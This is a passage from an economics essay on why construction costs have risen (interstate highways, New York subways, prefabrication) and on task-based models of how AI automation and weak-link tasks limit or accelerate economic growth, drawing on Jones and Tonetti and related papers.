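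Construction productivity has also been weak abroad. Goolsbee and Syverson report that it fell in 16 of 29 OECD countries between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for their economies as a whole. American land-use law can't have caused the weakness in other countries, although they may have tightened their own rules.

### What goes into a mile of highway

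Interstate highways are a good test because the network's length was fixed and federal standards kept the roads fairly uniform. *Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2021) combines state spending records with the opening dates of each stretch. A mile cost $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $24.5 million in the mid-1980s, in 2016 dollars. Adjusting for slope, water and population density made almost no difference to the increase, so it did not come from states leaving the hardest miles until last.

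Brooks and Liscow then used the relationship between wages and costs before 1970 to estimate how much wages contributed to the later increase in costs. Three measures of construction pay together accounted for only $0.35 million of the $5.9 million increase, and that amount was statistically insignificant. Materials prices barely rose in real terms, and land was too small a share of spending to be the main cause. They conclude that a Baumol-type explanation doesn't fit, because real construction wages were roughly flat.

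If the inputs cost about the same, each mile of highway must have used more of them. States built almost no noise walls before the early 1970s and steadily more afterwards. The share of miles with elevated road rose by 28 percent, and routes became more winding. In suburban Detroit, one leg of Interstate 696 opened in the 1960s with little resistance. A later leg, which threatened to split a largely Jewish neighbourhood, cost three times as much. After decades of opposition, the state agreed to hire a rabbi as a consultant, sink the whole leg below ground level and build three 700-foot plazas over it.

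Brooks and Liscow use the term "citizen voice" for the power residents gained over what the government built, through new environmental laws, court rulings and local campaigns. Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half of the increase in costs, and adding land-use lawsuits brings the total to 65 percent. These estimates rely on how costs varied with these factors before 1970, but in a separate test Brooks and Liscow found no significant relation between income and cost in those years. A strong relation appeared only after 1970, which supports the idea that residents had gained influence but makes the estimate of income's share less reliable. The federal government also paid 90 percent of the cost throughout, so states had little reason to refuse expensive requests.

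Some of the extra money bought quieter and less destructive roads, much as some of the extra school spending bought more teachers per pupil. Drivers may not have been worse off. In *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found that the price of a new lane mile more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, but that spending per mile driven on the interstates fell by 10 percent.

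### Subways in high-wage and low-wage countries

Helland and Tabarrok had already made an exception of New York's infrastructure, and international evidence supports them. The Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities* draws on a database of more than 900 rail projects in 59 countries and case studies of Boston, New York, Istanbul, Stockholm and several Italian cities. The project's researchers estimate that New York could build subways for about a tenth of what it pays now, which would match Italy's costs. They break this tenfold difference into factors that multiply together.

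| Source of New York's extra cost | Multiplies the total by |
|---|---|
| Labour | 1.5 |
| Procurement, including what contractors charge for taking on risk | 2 |
| Design and management | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Oversized and overdesigned structures, mainly stations | 2.5 to 3 |

Together these come to between 9 and 12. Labour accounts for less than a fifth of the tenfold difference on a logarithmic scale, and much of that is due to overstaffing. New York used 46 workers per shift to run and support a tunnel-boring machine, while people the researchers interviewed said it needed about 30. Two of the city's new stations are 300 and 400 metres long, although the trains are 186 metres long.

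Wages alone do not explain how countries rank on construction costs. Sweden and Turkey both build cheaply, although Swedish tunnel miners earn about $90,000 a year, with roughly as much again in benefits, while Turkish construction labourers cost $12 to $15 an hour. Labour makes up 20 to 30 percent of construction costs in both countries, compared with 40 to 60 percent in New York. Contractors who had worked in both Sweden and Turkey said that Sweden's high productivity made up for its high pay.

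These are differences in the level of costs, whereas the Baumol effect concerns their growth. The effect could still have raised subway costs in both Stockholm and New York, but it can't explain why New York's costs began to rise faster than the rest of the world's in the 1930s, or why London's did so only between the 1970s and the 1990s.

### Factories, robots and AI on building sites

Building in factories is an obvious alternative if building sites are hard to make efficient, but Lesprom reports that prefabricated homes in the United States fell from about a third of new housing at their peak in the 1960s to 5 percent. Potter argues that factories have rarely produced large savings because sections of a house need extra structure to withstand transport, and because transport costs limit each factory to customers within about a day's drive. Garcia and Molloy are more hopeful, noting that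 factory-built homes take far less labour and suggesting that building codes may have held them back.

There is still little evidence that robots or AI have lowered building costs. NAHB, the American homebuilders' association, lists AI, drones and 3D printing among the few ways construction has benefited from information technology, but the Goldman Sachs figures it reports show no sign of a turnaround in productivity by 2024. Potter thinks cheap robots could in theory raise productivity a great deal. But new methods spread slowly because a building depends on many subcontractors who work from sparse drawings and shared habits, and because a mistake with an unfamiliar technique can be very expensive.

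Halving labour costs would also lower the total price by much less than half. Construction makes up about 60 percent of the price of a new American house, and labour about half of that. If robots halved the labour cost and nothing else changed, the house would be about 15 percent cheaper. Halving labour costs on a New York subway project would save 20 to 30 percent, and the city would still pay seven or eight times as much as Italy does.

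## Slow-improving tasks as a limit on growth from AI

Cheaper labour on building sites would leave the cost of land and materials unchanged, and some economists expect a similar limit on growth from AI across the whole economy. Baumol showed in 1967 that growth fades when people can't do without the stagnant sector. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this result to tasks instead of industries. They treat AI as the latest stage in about 200 years of automation.

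### Why automated tasks lose their share of spending

In their model, the economy makes its output from a long list of tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Automation moves a task from workers to machines, and one unit of capital then does what one unit of labour did. With β for the fraction of tasks automated, K for capital and L for labour:

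capital's income / labour's income = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automation raises the first term, since machines earn income from more tasks. But as machines multiply, automated tasks get cheaper, and people buy only a little more of them. So spending on them falls relative to spending on tasks that still need people, which lowers the second term. In farming, for example, machines do most of the work, and farming's share of GDP is heading towards zero.

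Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy that starts with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In the simulation, growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, even as automation approaches 100 percent.

A simplified version shows how labour can keep the other two-thirds. If σ is one half and people save enough to keep the capital stock at three times yearly output, labour's share of income is 1 − β²/3.

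| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 92% |
| 90% | 73 | 73% |
| 99% | 6,733 | 67% |

In the last row, the whole workforce does a hundredth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much labour as it did at the start. Their output is still scarce compared with what machines produce, and people need it, so it takes up most of the spending.

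This outcome depends on the pace of automation. If automation is fast enough relative to saving, output outgrows the capital stock, capital becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises to 100 percent. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about how automation happens to tell which effect will be stronger.

### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Charles Jones, one of the three, later worked with Christopher Tonetti, a fellow economist at Stanford, to put numbers on the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start with an extreme case in which AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited. Split the economy into those tasks (X) and all the others (Z). Leaving out constants, total output Y satisfies:

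Y^(−k) = X^(−k) + Z^(−k), where k = (1−σ)/σ

Each term on the right, as a fraction of the total, equals that group's share of spending. If X becomes unlimited, its term drops to zero. When its share of spending was s, a fraction 1 − s of the total remains, and output has risen by the factor:

(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
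| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all the cognitive work that people could do remotely at about a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by a little under a fifth.

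These figures hold every other input fixed, which is too pessimistic if the automated tasks used to employ people. Suppose labour is the only input and the freed workers are just as good at the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). For a 30 percent share, output rises to 2.0 times its original level instead of 1.43 when σ is 0.5, and to almost 6 times instead of 4.2 when σ is 0.8. In the cognitive case, the freed workers would double the labour available for everything else. With the same amount of capital as before, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. That is still modest for an economy with unlimited intelligence, and it assumes that freed workers such as programmers would be good at remaining jobs such as electrical work.

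A large fall in productivity at an essential task can reduce output far more than an equally large improvement would raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two figures from Jones and Tonetti's recent work. Making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 percent before anyone has time to adjust. The second figure is very sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It corresponds to a σ of 0.2, and at 0.3 the fall would be 39 percent. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly, delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, for example if someone used an AI skilled at programming to hack the financial system.

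### Automated research and explosive growth

AI can also do research, and better ideas raise productivity everywhere. Aghion and colleagues model research as another set of tasks that can't replace one another. If AI takes over some of them once and then stops, output rises to a higher level but its long-run growth rate stays the same, because the steps that still need people set the pace. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining steps every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, and growth stays permanently higher:

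growth of ideas = (a + n) / (1 − φ)

Here a is the yearly gain in effective research per person from this concentration, and n is growth in the number of researchers. φ is above zero if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and below zero if they make them harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use a φ of −2. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 0.33 percent a year without automation, and by 1 percent if automation raises effective research per person by 2 percent a year.

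Growth explodes only under stronger conditions. If machines can do every task in production, and technology keeps improving, growth rates rise without limit. If machines can do every research task and φ is above zero, income becomes infinite at a finite date, at least in the mathematics. With σ below one, automating only a fixed fraction of the tasks isn't enough in either case. With σ equal to one it can be, even if machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough. (Jones's annotated copy of the chapter says one step in the published proof of this was wrong, and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

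Even full automation might not remove the limits on growth. If the easy discoveries have already been made, the remaining ones will be hard for AI too. Aghion and colleagues write that AI may help the fishermen, but it "would not change what is in the pond". Physical processes can also be weak links. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve.

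### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly tasks had been automated in the past, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential in each sector for decades and to estimate what fraction of each task machines did at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in the American private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

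From these dates and official data on output, wages and capital, Jones and Tonetti inferred that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They calculated that if machines had kept improving at that rate but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. By 2023, the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero, instead of the actual 42 percent, and further improvements in the machines would hardly have mattered.

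The chatbot's dates are a serious weakness. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They don't report the corresponding loss of growth, but their formula implies that it would be only about 3 or 4 percent of productivity growth, instead of 87 percent. The result therefore depends on ChatGPT being accurate to well within a factor of two on questions such as how much of a factory manager's work machines did in 1957. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show whether the answers are consistent but not whether they are right. The headline figure has also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

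The evidence that σ is below one is better. Most studies find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. One survey puts it at 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as they became vastly more powerful and more common. With a low σ, the share would be expected to fall, though it had risen in the late 1990s. This evidence doesn't show how readily AI's output could replace the tasks that people will still be doing in 2040, and the results in the earlier table depend heavily on that.

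The drag that economists have measured so far is fairly small. Vollrath estimated that the shift towards slow-improving industries slowed growth by only 0.1 points a year. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, in *Bottlenecks* (2023), found a larger effect in supply chains, where an industry innovates less when some of its suppliers improve much faster than others. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had been as even as in 1977–87. A small drag in the past is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's account, in which it stayed small because automation kept reaching new tasks.

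### Two simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the past, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 percentage points a year, growth reaches 9.6 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, income stays finite in both simulations, and growth eventually falls to half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower simulation, no one could tell from the growth figures whether such tasks exist for about 75 years.

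When the fraction of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if this number is above one:

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of output

It is about 2 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, which puts the slow simulation very close to the threshold. Even if the slow simulation never crosses the threshold, its growth would reach 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. Slightly faster automation would lead to explosive growth instead. The forecast of modest growth for the next few decades is much more robust than any claim about the long run.

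Growth in the fast simulation starts too high, at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, because the whole economy behaves like the computer industry from the first day. Later work has made it faster still. The May slides for Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show growth of 13 percent by 2040. The model was still changing when Jones and Tonetti (2026) issued *Past Automation and Future AI* as a working paper in November.

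Jones expects something between the two. *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay, says growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost every weak link. It also discloses that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and that the company approached him after he finished the essay.

### Faster automation and unmeasured gains

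Much of the disagreement is about how long the remaining tasks will remain unautomated. Davidson and co-authors (2026), as summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), model a network of technologies in which progress in one helps research in others. They find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related result for an economy in which machines learn from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the weak links, which are the tasks with the least data, get the most investment. In the limit, automation becomes complete and capital's share of income goes to 100 percent. These papers show that a low σ doesn't by itself rule out rapid growth, but they don't show that automation will be fast enough to produce it.

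Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but not their dates. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably do some kinds of work for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog's author expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. By then, the weak links would be things like energy, and how fast human work improves would no longer matter.

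He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would miss a recent break in the trend. His case for robots is weaker, because it extrapolates from progress on mostly cognitive benchmarks to physical work. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they still think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, which would be at least double the historical rate.

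Another reply is that GDP is the wrong measure. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that slow measured growth is compatible with large gains in living standards. In medicine, for example, official productivity figures miss the health gains that Ackley and colleagues counted. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, which might speed up research on diseases such as cancer even if total output grows slowly for years. But this reply applies only to gains that the statistics miss. If people can't get enough home care, very cheap software doesn't make up for the shortage, however well either is measured.

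### AI's effect on productivity so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's contribution to total American productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) report in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* that total factor productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average since AI investment took off in late 2022.

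However, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that the official figures, after a large upward revision, were showing signs of gains from AI.

A small effect so far is what one would expect from Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, but it is weak evidence for their theory because there are other possible explanations. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan write that companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, which can lower measured productivity at first.
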